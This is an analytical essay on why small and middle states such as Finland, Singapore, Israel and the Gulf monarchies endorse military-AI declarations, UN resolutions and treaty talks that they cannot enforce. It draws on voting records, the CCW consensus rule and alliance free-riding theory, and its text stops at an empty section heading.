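# Small and middle states' incentives toward AI safety commitments they cannot enforce

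## What is an AI commitment that a state cannot enforce?

In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and published a declaration on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 signed on the day, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The list of endorsers in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. It includes Finland and Singapore but not the United States, China or Russia.

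Neither Finland nor Singapore can make any of those three powers follow the declaration. Their endorsement is an unenforceable commitment, meaning a promise whose maker cannot make others show the same restraint and often cannot check whether they do. Small and middle states make many such commitments when they sign summit texts, vote for United Nations resolutions, join networks of AI testing bodies and press for treaties. The countries with the most advanced weapons and models remain free to ignore all of these. A government might still sign to gain influence, an ally's goodwill or access to a supplier's chips, or because it would give up nothing by keeping the rule.

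### The terms

A small state is too weak to change the behaviour of the leading military and AI powers on its own. Population and military strength are poor guides to whether a state is small in this sense. Israel, for example, has one of the most capable armed forces in its region but cannot set terms for the United States or China. A middle power has substantial economic, technical or diplomatic influence but cannot match either country. The two categories overlap, and Singapore could be placed in either.

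Scholars have never agreed on which countries are middle powers. Some classify countries by material and military capability, others by regional influence, conduct in international bodies, or how a country describes itself (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Writers on AI have tended to mean the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues reject that test because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. They count any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy AI through its market, regional influence or regulatory activity. Whether "middle powers" agree on something may therefore depend on which countries are counted.

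Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To decide which countries host a frontier developer, Schwab and colleagues use the threshold from a 2025 California law, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. France and Canada narrowly count as middle powers because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models below that threshold. One drawback is that the threshold stays fixed as the frontier advances.

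Military AI is any AI that armed forces use, from logistics and intelligence to target selection. The term "autonomous weapon" is much narrower and covers only weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The UN guidance quoted in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives a similar definition. A drone that finds and attacks a tank unaided is an autonomous weapon. Software that recommends a building as a target to an officer, who then orders the strike, is military AI but not an autonomous weapon.

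Campaigners also distinguish autonomous weapons from broader military AI. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) states that autonomous weapons are on the battlefield in Ukraine, and separately discusses reports linking broader military AI to civilian harm in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza. A treaty on autonomous weapons alone could leave much of this broader military AI unregulated.

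### Compelling, checking and affording

"Cannot enforce" can mean that a state cannot make others follow a rule, that it cannot verify whether they do, or that it cannot safely keep its own promise if an adversary does not. These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone.

Middle powers have to govern AI models built abroad by companies they can neither license nor tax. Several have set up bodies to test those models. The testing has worked at least in part, but Schwab and colleagues found that almost every such body in their sample lacks the power to act on its findings. Outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions they studied legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A national tester could therefore find that a new model is good at breaking into power grids and publish the result, and the release could still go ahead.

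A state may also be able to punish a violation but unable to detect it. In the A Coruña text, REAIM governments agreed that AI systems that help commanders make decisions should support human judgement, not replace it. Two armies might use software that proposes targets for an officer to approve, with the officer spending ten minutes on each target in one army and ten seconds in the other (the figures are invented). Neither satellite images nor a foreign inspector counting equipment would reveal the difference, so even a great power able to punish the second army would not know there was a violation to punish. The declaration's provisions on sharing information help little because they are voluntary and apply only where consistent with national security.

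Whether a state can afford its promise is a separate matter again, and nuclear weapons give a clean example. Singapore cannot make any nuclear power disarm. Yet it already complies with every prohibition in the treaty banning nuclear weapons and could join without changing its conduct, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Singapore* profile. Keeping that promise would demand no new sacrifice, whatever the nuclear powers did. (Singapore has not joined, so a low price does not by itself produce a signature.)

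Finland's experience with landmines shows the opposite. It joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 2012 and has since left, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. Finland knew Russia's position but considered it too dangerous to give up the mines while its neighbor kept them.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, was referring to this third problem when he spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" at A Coruña, Dawn reported. In game theory, this is a situation in which two players would both do better if both showed restraint, but each gains by abandoning it whatever the other does. Brekelmans said governments want responsible limits but do not want to limit themselves in comparison with adversaries.

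### What each kind of commitment binds

Ranked roughly from weakest to strongest in law, the promises are summit declarations, General Assembly votes, technical networks, supplier contracts and treaties. The first three create little or no legal duty, so their order depends more on what they commit a government to do in practice.

A summit declaration is not binding. No REAIM vote can impose a text on a state that objects; each government chooses whether to endorse it. In the A Coruña text, the endorsing governments "invite" states, companies and others to take steps such as testing systems, training operators and keeping records, but there are no inspections or penalties. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, treats endorsement as an indicator of a state's support for limits on military AI, which seems right.

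The declaration's contents fit that reading. An expert commission set up through REAIM made five core recommendations in 2025, and the declaration includes two of them. It leaves out a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue, and a central network of experts. Each of these would have required governments either to accept a legal limit or to pay for a standing institution.

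A vote in the UN General Assembly carries slightly more weight, because it puts a government's position on the public record in a body to which nearly every state belongs. No great power has a veto there, but Assembly resolutions generally only recommend, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026), who work in the UN's disarmament office, note in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. Diplomats can reuse a resolution's wording in later talks, though they are less likely to treat it as settled if the resolution passed by a vote over objections. A large majority therefore has little more than political weight. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but that same autumn a conference of 128 states could not agree to begin negotiating a treaty.

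Joining a technical network commits a government's staff and budget more than it binds the state itself. The main network for frontier AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government bodies compare ways of testing models. Members take on no legal duty to restrict anything, but they must employ people who can run the tests. Once colleagues abroad use the same methods, they will notice if a government quietly stops testing. Because the commitment is to gather information, it helps with verification but not with compulsion.

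A supplier contract may be far easier to enforce than any declaration, but the stronger party is the one enforcing it. Suppose a small state buys 10,000 advanced chips for a data centre and promises that no company from a named rival country will use them. If it breaks the promise, the supplier can withhold the next shipment, or the supplier's government can refuse the export licence. The buyer usually has no comparable leverage over the supplier.

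A treaty binds a state under international law, across changes of government, until the state withdraws. But it binds only states that join. A government can allow a treaty's text to be adopted and then not join, or join with a reservation that exempts it from part of the text. Legal force also does not guarantee inspection or punishment. If commitments were ranked by how quickly a breach has consequences, a supplier contract would often rank above a treaty.

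### Consensus in the CCW

The talks most likely to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 framework agreement with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

Consensus is weaker than unanimity. Ebo and Prizeman's practical definition is the absence of a formal objection. A state can put its dislike of a text on record and still let it through, but one formal objection blocks it. In other UN processes, supporters have had a way around an objection. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Some delegates argued that such overwhelming support amounted to consensus, but the conference's president ruled that it did not. Supporters then took the text to the General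 Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

The CCW's consensus rule has a weaker legal basis than its reputation suggests. Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, writing for Disarmament Insight (2011), noted that neither the convention's article on decisions nor its rules of procedure contains the word "consensus". Under the article, states adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the convention, which was by consensus, and the rules refer back to the article. Some of the states present in 1980 opposed a strict rule and went along only because they had few objections to that particular text. Caughley concluded that lesser decisions need not require consensus, but in practice states have required it. The mandate of the expert group on autonomous weapons, reproduced in the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report*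 (2025), explicitly requires it to work and report by consensus.

The effect was visible in November 2026, when the parties met to decide what should follow the group's work. A majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the drafts through the final night. It appeared in the newsletter of an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the changes in wording are still informative. "Protocol" was replaced by "instrument", and at about two in the morning the draft still had states negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those terms, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Jurist reported that the parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether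 the result will be binding.

An objection can also stop the work before states discuss any substance. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with limits on observers, so the annual CCW meeting was held informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

The consensus rule gives small states formal equality with large ones. Estonia, Finland, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Singapore were all parties at the 2025 meeting, with the same power to object as Russia. But an objection can only block a new rule, so this power is most useful to states that don't want one. Consensus also makes states' positions harder to identify. Ebo and Prizeman observe that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus and keep their own doubts quiet. It must also be possible for a government to support a strict ban while expecting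 another state to block it, and so get credit for its support without being bound by the ban.

### The seven states

Seven states are the main cases. The table simplifies, most of all in the column on threats, where Singapore names no enemy and two countries that are enemies of each other have attacked Qatar.

| State | Main adversary or threat | Main security partner | AI asset |
|---|---|---|---|
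| Finland | Russia, across a border of about 1,300 km | NATO, above all the United States | The LUMI supercomputer; strong research base |
| Estonia | Russia | NATO, above all the United States | Digital public services; makers of military robots |
| Israel | Iran and allied armed groups | United States | Military AI with combat use; large technology and arms industries |
| Singapore | No declared enemy; exposed to US–China conflict and to disrupted trade | United States, without a mutual defence treaty | Data centres; government expertise in testing AI |
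| United Arab Emirates | Iran | United States | The AI company G42; the Falcon models; large data centres |
| Saudi Arabia | Iran, and the Houthi movement in Yemen | United States | The state-owned AI company Humain; capital and energy |
| Qatar | Iran; also Israel, which struck Doha in 2025 | United States, which has a major air base there | Sovereign wealth to invest in AI; Arabic-language models |

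The United States is the main security partner in every row, directly or through NATO. It also hosts many of the frontier developers and was one of the two powers that resisted a treaty mandate in Geneva. For all seven governments, a position on AI rules is therefore partly a position towards the country that protects them. The threats they face have much less in common. Finland and Estonia border Russia, a nuclear power that can block any CCW text. Israel and the Gulf monarchies worry chiefly about a regional rival, while Singapore has no particular army against which to judge what it would give up by making a promise.

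## What have these states signed, and how have they voted?

The seven governments' records on military AI differ a good deal, so their dependence on the United States does not decide their positions. When the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025, Israel voted against it and Saudi Arabia abstained, while the other five did neither.

The table shows how the seven states, and the United States for comparison, voted in five General Assembly votes and whether they signed the A Coruña declaration. It covers only military AI, so it leaves out the frontier AI summits. It also leaves out the US-led Political Declaration of 2023 and the first two REAIM texts. The 2024 columns follow the official roll calls in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and its *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for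 international peace* (2024). For 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists every state that voted against and, for two of the three texts, every state that abstained. On those two texts, a state on neither list either voted in favour or was absent. Only 16 of the 193 members missed each vote, so such a state is much more likely to have voted in favour.

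| State | Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Military AI, 2024 | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Military AI, 2025 | AI in nuclear command, 2025 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | For | For | For or absent | For or absent | Not against | Endorsed |
| Estonia | Abstained | For | For or absent | For or absent | Not against | Not endorsed |
| Israel | Abstained | For | Against | Against | Against | Not endorsed |
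| Singapore | For | For | For or absent | For or absent | Not against | Endorsed |
| United Arab Emirates | For | Did not vote | For or absent | For or absent | Not against | Not endorsed |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Not against | Not endorsed |
| Qatar | For | For | For or absent | For or absent | Not against | Not endorsed |
| *United States* | For | For | Against | Against | Against | Not endorsed |
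| *All states (for–against–abstaining)* | 166–3–15 | 159–2–5 | 164–6–7 | 167–5–5 | 118–9–44 | 45 endorsers |

Finland and Singapore have the steadiest records. Israel and Estonia both changed their positions after 2024, in opposite directions. Saudi Arabia abstained on all four texts on autonomous weapons and military AI, and so did Iran, its main adversary. The gap in the Emirati row probably means little, since the vote took place on Christmas Eve and 27 members missed it.

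### What a vote in favour asked of a state

None of these resolutions required any army to change anything. Austria introduced the 2024 text on autonomous weapons with co-sponsors that included none of the seven. In practice, it led to two days of informal consultations in New York. Stop Killer Robots complained in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that a few heavily armed states had insisted on cutting the text back. The United States could vote for the reduced version.

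In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to finish drafting the elements of a possible instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". It made a more pointed request than in 2024, and directed it to the Geneva forum instead of setting up a meeting in New York. Estonia, which abstained in 2024 and probably voted in favour in 2025, may therefore have been responding to different proposals, even though the two resolutions share a title.

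The military AI resolution of 2025 led to a meeting of states and non-governmental organisations in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) notes that the United States opposed the 2025 resolution after supporting a similar one a year earlier. Israel also moved from support to opposition.

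### The votes of 1 December 2025

The Assembly voted on all three AI texts that morning. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. The same states except Belarus opposed the resolution on military AI. Belarus, Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

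In the third text, which was new, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, the systems leaders use to monitor threats and order the use of nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that principle. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. China, India and Pakistan were among the 44 states that abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

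Their stated reasons varied, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for these systems. Pakistan considered the text too narrow and said it overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage and disclose their arrangements. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear powers also wanted to prevent the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create.

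Of the seven, only Israel voted against. The vote totals don't show whether each of the other six voted in favour, abstained or was absent. Because 44 members abstained and 22 did not vote, it would be rash to assume that the six supported the text.

A state without nuclear weapons has no nuclear command system, so it could support this resolution without changing anything it does. If that were all governments considered, the resolution should have done about as well as the other two, but it received 46 fewer votes than the one on autonomous weapons. Some governments presumably thought it would be diplomatically awkward to tell a nuclear-armed ally how to run its arsenal.

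### The votes of autumn 2026

Member states vote twice on Assembly resolutions on disarmament, first in the First Committee, where every member has a seat, and some weeks later in the full Assembly, where more of them tend to vote. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted for the autonomous weapons resolution in committee. The committee total was 156 in November 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and 161 in 2024. Support therefore dipped in 2025 and then recovered to slightly above its 2024 level. The 164 votes of December 2025 were cast in the full Assembly, so comparing them with the 2026 committee total would make support look flat.

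Not all texts about AI win majorities this large. In November 2026 another Assembly committee voted on a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI. It passed by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, and the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The dispute was over which institution should lead. Since European governments were willing to resist that draft, their support for the weapons resolutions does not simply reflect a habit of voting for any text about AI.

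### Who endorsed A Coruña

Thirty-five governments initially endorsed the A Coruña declaration in February 2026, and the total rose to 40 by the end of that month and 45 by July. RSIS put the totals for the earlier REAIM texts at more than 50 in 2023 and more than 60 in 2024. China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 text, only the United States endorsed the 2024 text, and neither endorsed the A Coruña declaration.

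Late additions have therefore not made up the loss. The Netherlands and South Korea, the co-chairs of REAIM, also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI and meant them to bring the summits' ideas to more states. For that reason, RSIS rejects the explanation that governments had moved on to the Assembly, where a parallel discussion of military AI began in 2024.

The resolution and the summit declaration had common sponsors, so their totals are worth comparing. In December 2025, 167 of the UN's 193 members voted for the Dutch and South Korean resolution. Two months later, 85 states attended the summit and barely half that number endorsed its declaration. The Assembly had mainly agreed to hold talks, whereas the declaration describes what governments should do with their own armed forces. Some governments that welcomed a discussion evidently hesitated to endorse a list of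 practices, even a voluntary one.

Only two of the seven, Finland and Singapore, appear on the list that Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs keeps. The only EU members that did not endorse are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. Morocco is the only Arab state on the list.

A name missing from the summit list is weaker evidence of a government's position than an abstention, because a diplomat has to be present to abstain. A government may be missing because it objected to the text, did not attend, or had a ministry that did not finish its paperwork. Ten governments added their names after the summit, so some of the initial absences were only delays.

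### Geneva, November 2026

Governments faced a more demanding decision at the CCW Review Conference of 16–21 November 2026 than in an Assembly vote, because the conference could have started treaty negotiations. The expert group had finished its work in September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining these weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold considered the group's final report heavily diluted and blamed the United States and Russia.

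Support for negotiating had been growing before that dilution. Automated Decision Research monitors states' positions for the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 states that were willing, at the end of 2025, to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Another 26 said they were willing in March 2026, and four more had done so by early September. Seventy of these 76 states were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

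Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the Monday, and some formal meetings were cancelled because of its objections to the rules of procedure. Delegations still considered a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a clear majority backed it. About a dozen states wanted to finish negotiating within one year. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number in favour of binding rules at 98. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, put it at around 100 and listed the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

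Løvold reports that by Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed language. The alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", and the alternative to "protocol" was "instrument or instruments". A protocol would be a treaty, whereas an "instrument" could also be a political declaration.

Delegates were also arguing over what the new text should do. One sentence now suggested that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". For a state that builds autonomous weapons, the text's content matters at least as much as its legal form, because a binding treaty that restated existing law might prohibit nothing that is legal today.

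A compromise emerged on Friday afternoon for a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify the existing law of war and develop further rules "where appropriate". Few people in the room seemed to know what this meant, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. Meanwhile, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind.

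The majority then made several concessions to try to reach consensus. The wording changed from "framework protocol" to "protocol", and then to an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol". The next draft dropped the presumption, and before the talks ended, the overnight changes that Russia sought also removed the promise of prohibitions and the word "negotiate".

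The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, so any party can still block the result in 2028. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the deal was disappointing "but could have been much worse". Both views are defensible, because the parties kept the talks going and set a date but removed nearly every word that would have committed them to a particular outcome. Some observers and former officers now want to pursue a treaty outside the CCW.

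Of the seven states, the Reuters report places only Israel with the opponents. Most of the seven evidently left the drafting to others, judging by how often they spoke. At the expert group's session in March 2026, 26 countries made five or more statements, including Israel and Singapore but not Finland, Estonia or the three Gulf states.

### Does threat, alliance or military strength explain the record?

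Perhaps threatened states keep their options open. Singapore, which has no declared enemy, supported nearly everything, and Israel opposed the most. Of the five EU members missing from the A Coruña list, all but Slovakia border Russia or its Kaliningrad exclave. The 2024 vote on autonomous weapons divided Europe along similar lines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained.

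Facing a threat may make a government more cautious, but it does not reliably predict which promises that government will avoid. Finland has a far longer border with Russia than Estonia does, yet it voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and endorsed the A Coruña declaration. Norway also borders Russia, and it co-sponsored the resolution. Ukraine endorsed the declaration even while at war with Russia. Iran is the main threat to both Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but the Emirates voted for the resolution and Saudi Arabia abstained.

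Alliance with the United States is a weaker general explanation, at least in its simple form, because all seven states rely on American protection and yet they differ. A more useful version is that allies copy American votes. Israel did so closely. It voted with the United States on both military AI resolutions, with both countries switching from yes to no in the same year, and also joined it in opposing the other two texts of 2025. The exception was the 2024 autonomous weapons resolution, on which Israel abstained and the United States voted in favour. Argentina also moved towards the American position. It voted for both resolutions in 2024, then abstained on both of their successors and opposed the nuclear text.

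Estonia abstained when the United States voted in favour, but stopped abstaining once the United States voted against. No NATO member joined the United States in opposing either the autonomous weapons resolution or the military AI resolution in 2025. Twenty-four of the alliance's 32 members endorsed A Coruña, but the United States did not. Britain and France voted with the United States only on nuclear command, where both have arsenals of their own to protect.

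The third possibility is that states resist rules on weapons they are good at making. Israel, Russia and the United States fit this explanation, since all three have advanced military technology and opposed binding rules in Geneva. But Britain, France and South Korea also have sophisticated armed forces, and they voted for both resolutions in 2024 and endorsed A Coruña. Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, abstained on autonomous weapons in both years and then endorsed the declaration. Saudi Arabia abstained four times, though it has no arms industry comparable to Israel's.

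Military strength also changes too slowly to explain sudden switches in voting. Israel and the United States both voted for the military AI resolution in December 2024 and against its successor a year later. American policy had changed in between, and Israel's vote changed with it.

Some votes fit none of the three explanations. Burundi supported both resolutions in 2024 and opposed all three resolutions a year later, although it is neither a close American ally nor a developer of advanced weapons. A few governments may have voted because of bargains or grievances unrelated to AI.

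### Why the comparison proves less than it seems to

Israel cast every vote against among the seven states. It has also made the most use of military AI in combat, faces a serious regional threat and has close ties to Washington. Any of these could explain its votes, and the table cannot show which does. Among the other six, Saudi Arabia's four abstentions, Estonia's one and the missing signatures still need explaining, and the signatures may be missing for different reasons in different states.

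Finland and Estonia are not fully separate cases either. EU members consult one another on UN votes and often try to vote alike. In 2024, 22 of the 27 voted for the autonomous weapons resolution and five abstained. A year later, only Poland still abstained. Estonia may have changed its mind about the weapons, or it may have decided that voting differently from its partners was not worth the trouble. The same problem affects the A Coruña total. EU members make up 22 of the 45 endorsers, and counting them as 22 independent decisions would overstate how much evidence the list provides.

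Support also shrinks as the question becomes more specific. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted for the Assembly's resolution, about 100 supported binding rules in Geneva, and 76 had said they would negotiate on the draft then available. The groups do not match exactly, since some states in the first and third are not parties to the CCW. Even so, dozens of governments that vote for the resolution have never said they would negotiate on a particular text, so their votes are poor evidence of what they would accept in a treaty.

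A change in one state's position is somewhat better evidence than a difference between states, because the state's borders and alliances stay roughly the same. Estonia had the same neighbour and allies in December 2025 as in December 2024. But its main ally had changed sides in the vote, most of its EU partners were voting in favour, and the resolution had been rewritten, so the comparison still leaves at least three possible causes.

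## When does a small state gain by restraining itself, and when by free-riding?

A small state that gives up a useful weapon, or turns away an investor who wants lax rules for a data centre, bears the whole loss itself, while any reduction in risk benefits every country. The state also benefits when others restrain themselves, whether or not it does the same, so it has a reason to free-ride, which means enjoying that benefit without giving anything up. If governments still promise to make such sacrifices, they must expect some other benefit in return.

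### Why small allies contribute less

The standard account of free-riding between states comes from research on military spending. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treated an alliance's ability to deter attack as a public good. An extra member can enjoy it at little cost to the rest, and the rest cannot easily exclude a member that pays too little. Each government weighs the price of another unit of defence against the benefit to its own country and ignores the benefit to its allies. The alliance therefore ends up with less defence than its members would choose together.

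Small members of an alliance also tend to pay less than their share. Olson and Zeckhauser imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that can buy defence at the same price. Big Atlantis is larger and values each unit more. It keeps buying until another unit is no longer worth the price. By then the alliance has more defence than Little Atlantis would have paid for alone, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. The result is less extreme once the model allows for what each country must give up to pay for defence, but the larger ally still pays more than its share.

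Olson and Zeckhauser checked this against 1964 figures for 14 NATO members. Countries with larger economies did tend to spend a larger percentage of national income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%.

Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 and spent 7.7%. It was using its army to hold on to Angola, a national aim unrelated to NATO. The theory allows for less free-riding when a contribution also serves such an aim, when members are in extreme danger, or when they split the cost of each additional unit. NATO split the cost of pipelines and supply depots that way, and the smaller members paid a larger percentage of their incomes toward them.

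Later research has cast more doubt on the link between size and free-riding than on free-riding itself. Large countries have wider military interests, so their higher spending does not prove that small allies are free-riding. To avoid this problem, *Free-riding in alliances* (Neumayer and Plumper, 2014) estimated how the smaller NATO allies' spending responded to growth in American and Soviet spending between 1956 and 1988. It found that the vast majority did free-ride, but the smallest did so no more than the others. *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley, 2021) examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of GDP free-ride. *Free riding in NATO after the Rise of Russia* (Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen, 2023) found no effect of size in NATO from 2009 to 2019, though allies with exposed borders spent more.

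NATO's estimates for 2026 nearly reverse the original pattern. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia, the three Baltic states on Russia's border, are expected to spend between 4.9% and 5.3% of GDP on defence, compared with a little over 3% for the United States, according to *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, a research centre in Tallinn.

Pressure from the leading ally also matters. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* notes that in the 1970s Washington had far more success getting South Korea to build up its defences than it had with Japan, whose economy was 25 times larger. South Korea faced the threat of a land invasion and feared that American troops would leave. Zeckhauser, looking back on the 1966 paper, thought such pressure would work best when the sums involved were small. Signing an AI declaration costs much less than fielding an armoured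 brigade, so an ally might obtain a signature more easily.

An exposed border that makes a state spend heavily on the common defence should also make it reluctant to disarm, so the Baltic figures don't imply that exposed states will also be willing to restrain themselves. The tanks Estonia buys protect Estonia first and its allies second, whereas giving up a weapon would leave it more exposed while the benefit went to everyone.

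### Small agreements or shallow ones

Nobody can force a sovereign state to keep a treaty, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving, given how the others would react. Barrett (1994) modelled environmental treaties of this kind in two ways, and in both they achieved little when many countries shared the resource.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 100 identical states could give up some use of AI, which would lose it 5 but make every state, including itself, better off by 1.2. If all 100 took part, each would gain 115. But only a group of five would hold together. Each member gains 1, since 5 × 1.2 − 5 = 1. If one left, the other four would each be losing 5 for a benefit of 4.8, so they would leave too, and the first to leave would lose its gain of 1. In a group of six, a member could leave, count on the other five to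 continue, and get 6 instead of 2.2.

Now suppose that each state's restraint is worth only 0.06 to every state. No group smaller than 84 is worth joining, so 84 states can sign and stay. Yet even if all 100 took part, each would gain just 1. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, also concluded that a few countries can achieve a good deal by cooperating, but that cooperation among many lasts only when there is little to gain.

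This is only a tendency. Karp and Simon (2012) showed that the result depends on the formulas earlier researchers chose, and found conditions under which a large group holds together even when the gains are large. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, let members cooperate partially and found that a small group can grow large over time. They still found a trade-off between narrow, deep, lasting agreements and broad, shallow, brief ones.

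The fall in REAIM endorsements fits this tendency. According to Dawn, Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The American refusal to sign may have mattered just as much.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that a small state would gain L = 100 if every state restrained itself in some use of AI. The state accounts for a share s = 0.01 of the risk and would lose k = 5 by restraining itself. If it does so and no other state changes course, it gains sL = 1 and loses 5, so it should not restrain itself.

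The answer can change if the state's pledge makes universal restraint more likely. If the pledge raises that probability by d, the state gains sL + dL, or 1 + 100d, and breaks even when d is about 0.04, an increase of four percentage points. (The exact figure is 4.04 points, because the sum counts the state's own share twice if everyone holds back.) At that point, four-fifths of the gain comes from the pledge's influence on other states.

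The required influence is very sensitive to the cost of restraint and to anything else the state gains or loses by signing. The first column of figures in the table is the cost of restraint minus any side benefits of signing, plus any side penalties.

| Invented case | Net cost to the state | Increase needed in the chance of universal restraint |
|---|---|---|
| It already follows the rule | 0 | None |
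| An ally's goodwill is worth 3 | 2 | 1 point |
| Base case | 5 | 4 points |
| An ally's displeasure costs it 10 | 15 | 14 points |
| It faces a stronger adversary, and restraint costs 40 | 40 | 39 points |

Four points is a lot of influence for one small state. If such influence added up across countries, no more than 25 states could have that much each. The typical signatory of a declaration probably has far less, which suggests that it expects either to give up very little or to gain some separate benefit. A few governments can have more influence than average, for instance by drafting the text or bringing a coalition of other states with them.

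A cynical government would also notice that the influence comes from the pledge itself, so it could make the pledge and then avoid the burden of complying.

### Restraint, enforcement and empty signatures

People use "free-riding" for several kinds of conduct that need different remedies. The simplest is free-riding on others' restraint. In the example above, if every other state holds back, a state ends up with 95 if it complies and 99 if it carries on as before.

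A state can also follow the rule and free-ride on others' enforcement. Suppose inspections and testing would lower each state's payoff by another 2. A government that follows the rule but leaves the checking to others ends up with 95 instead of 93. This does no harm while others are willing to do the checking. Olson and Zeckhauser found something similar in the UN's accounts for 1961, where members with larger economies came closer to paying their full assessments, or paid more than that.

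A state can also sign without complying. It keeps its 99 and gains an ally's goodwill worth 3, which leaves it with 102 until somebody finds out. On these numbers, the state does better this way than by complying or openly refusing to sign, so much depends on the chance of exposure. That chance is low for a rule on how carefully officers review targets, and much higher for a rule against deploying a particular weapon in public view.

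How a small state can free-ride depends on which AI systems it can build or buy. Most small states train no frontier models, so they have no training of their own to restrain. In that field they can free-ride only on enforcement, by not paying for testers or not inspecting the data centres on their soil. But small states can buy or build military AI, such as armed drones and targeting software, and can refuse to limit it while others limit theirs.

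### Totals, weakest links and best shots

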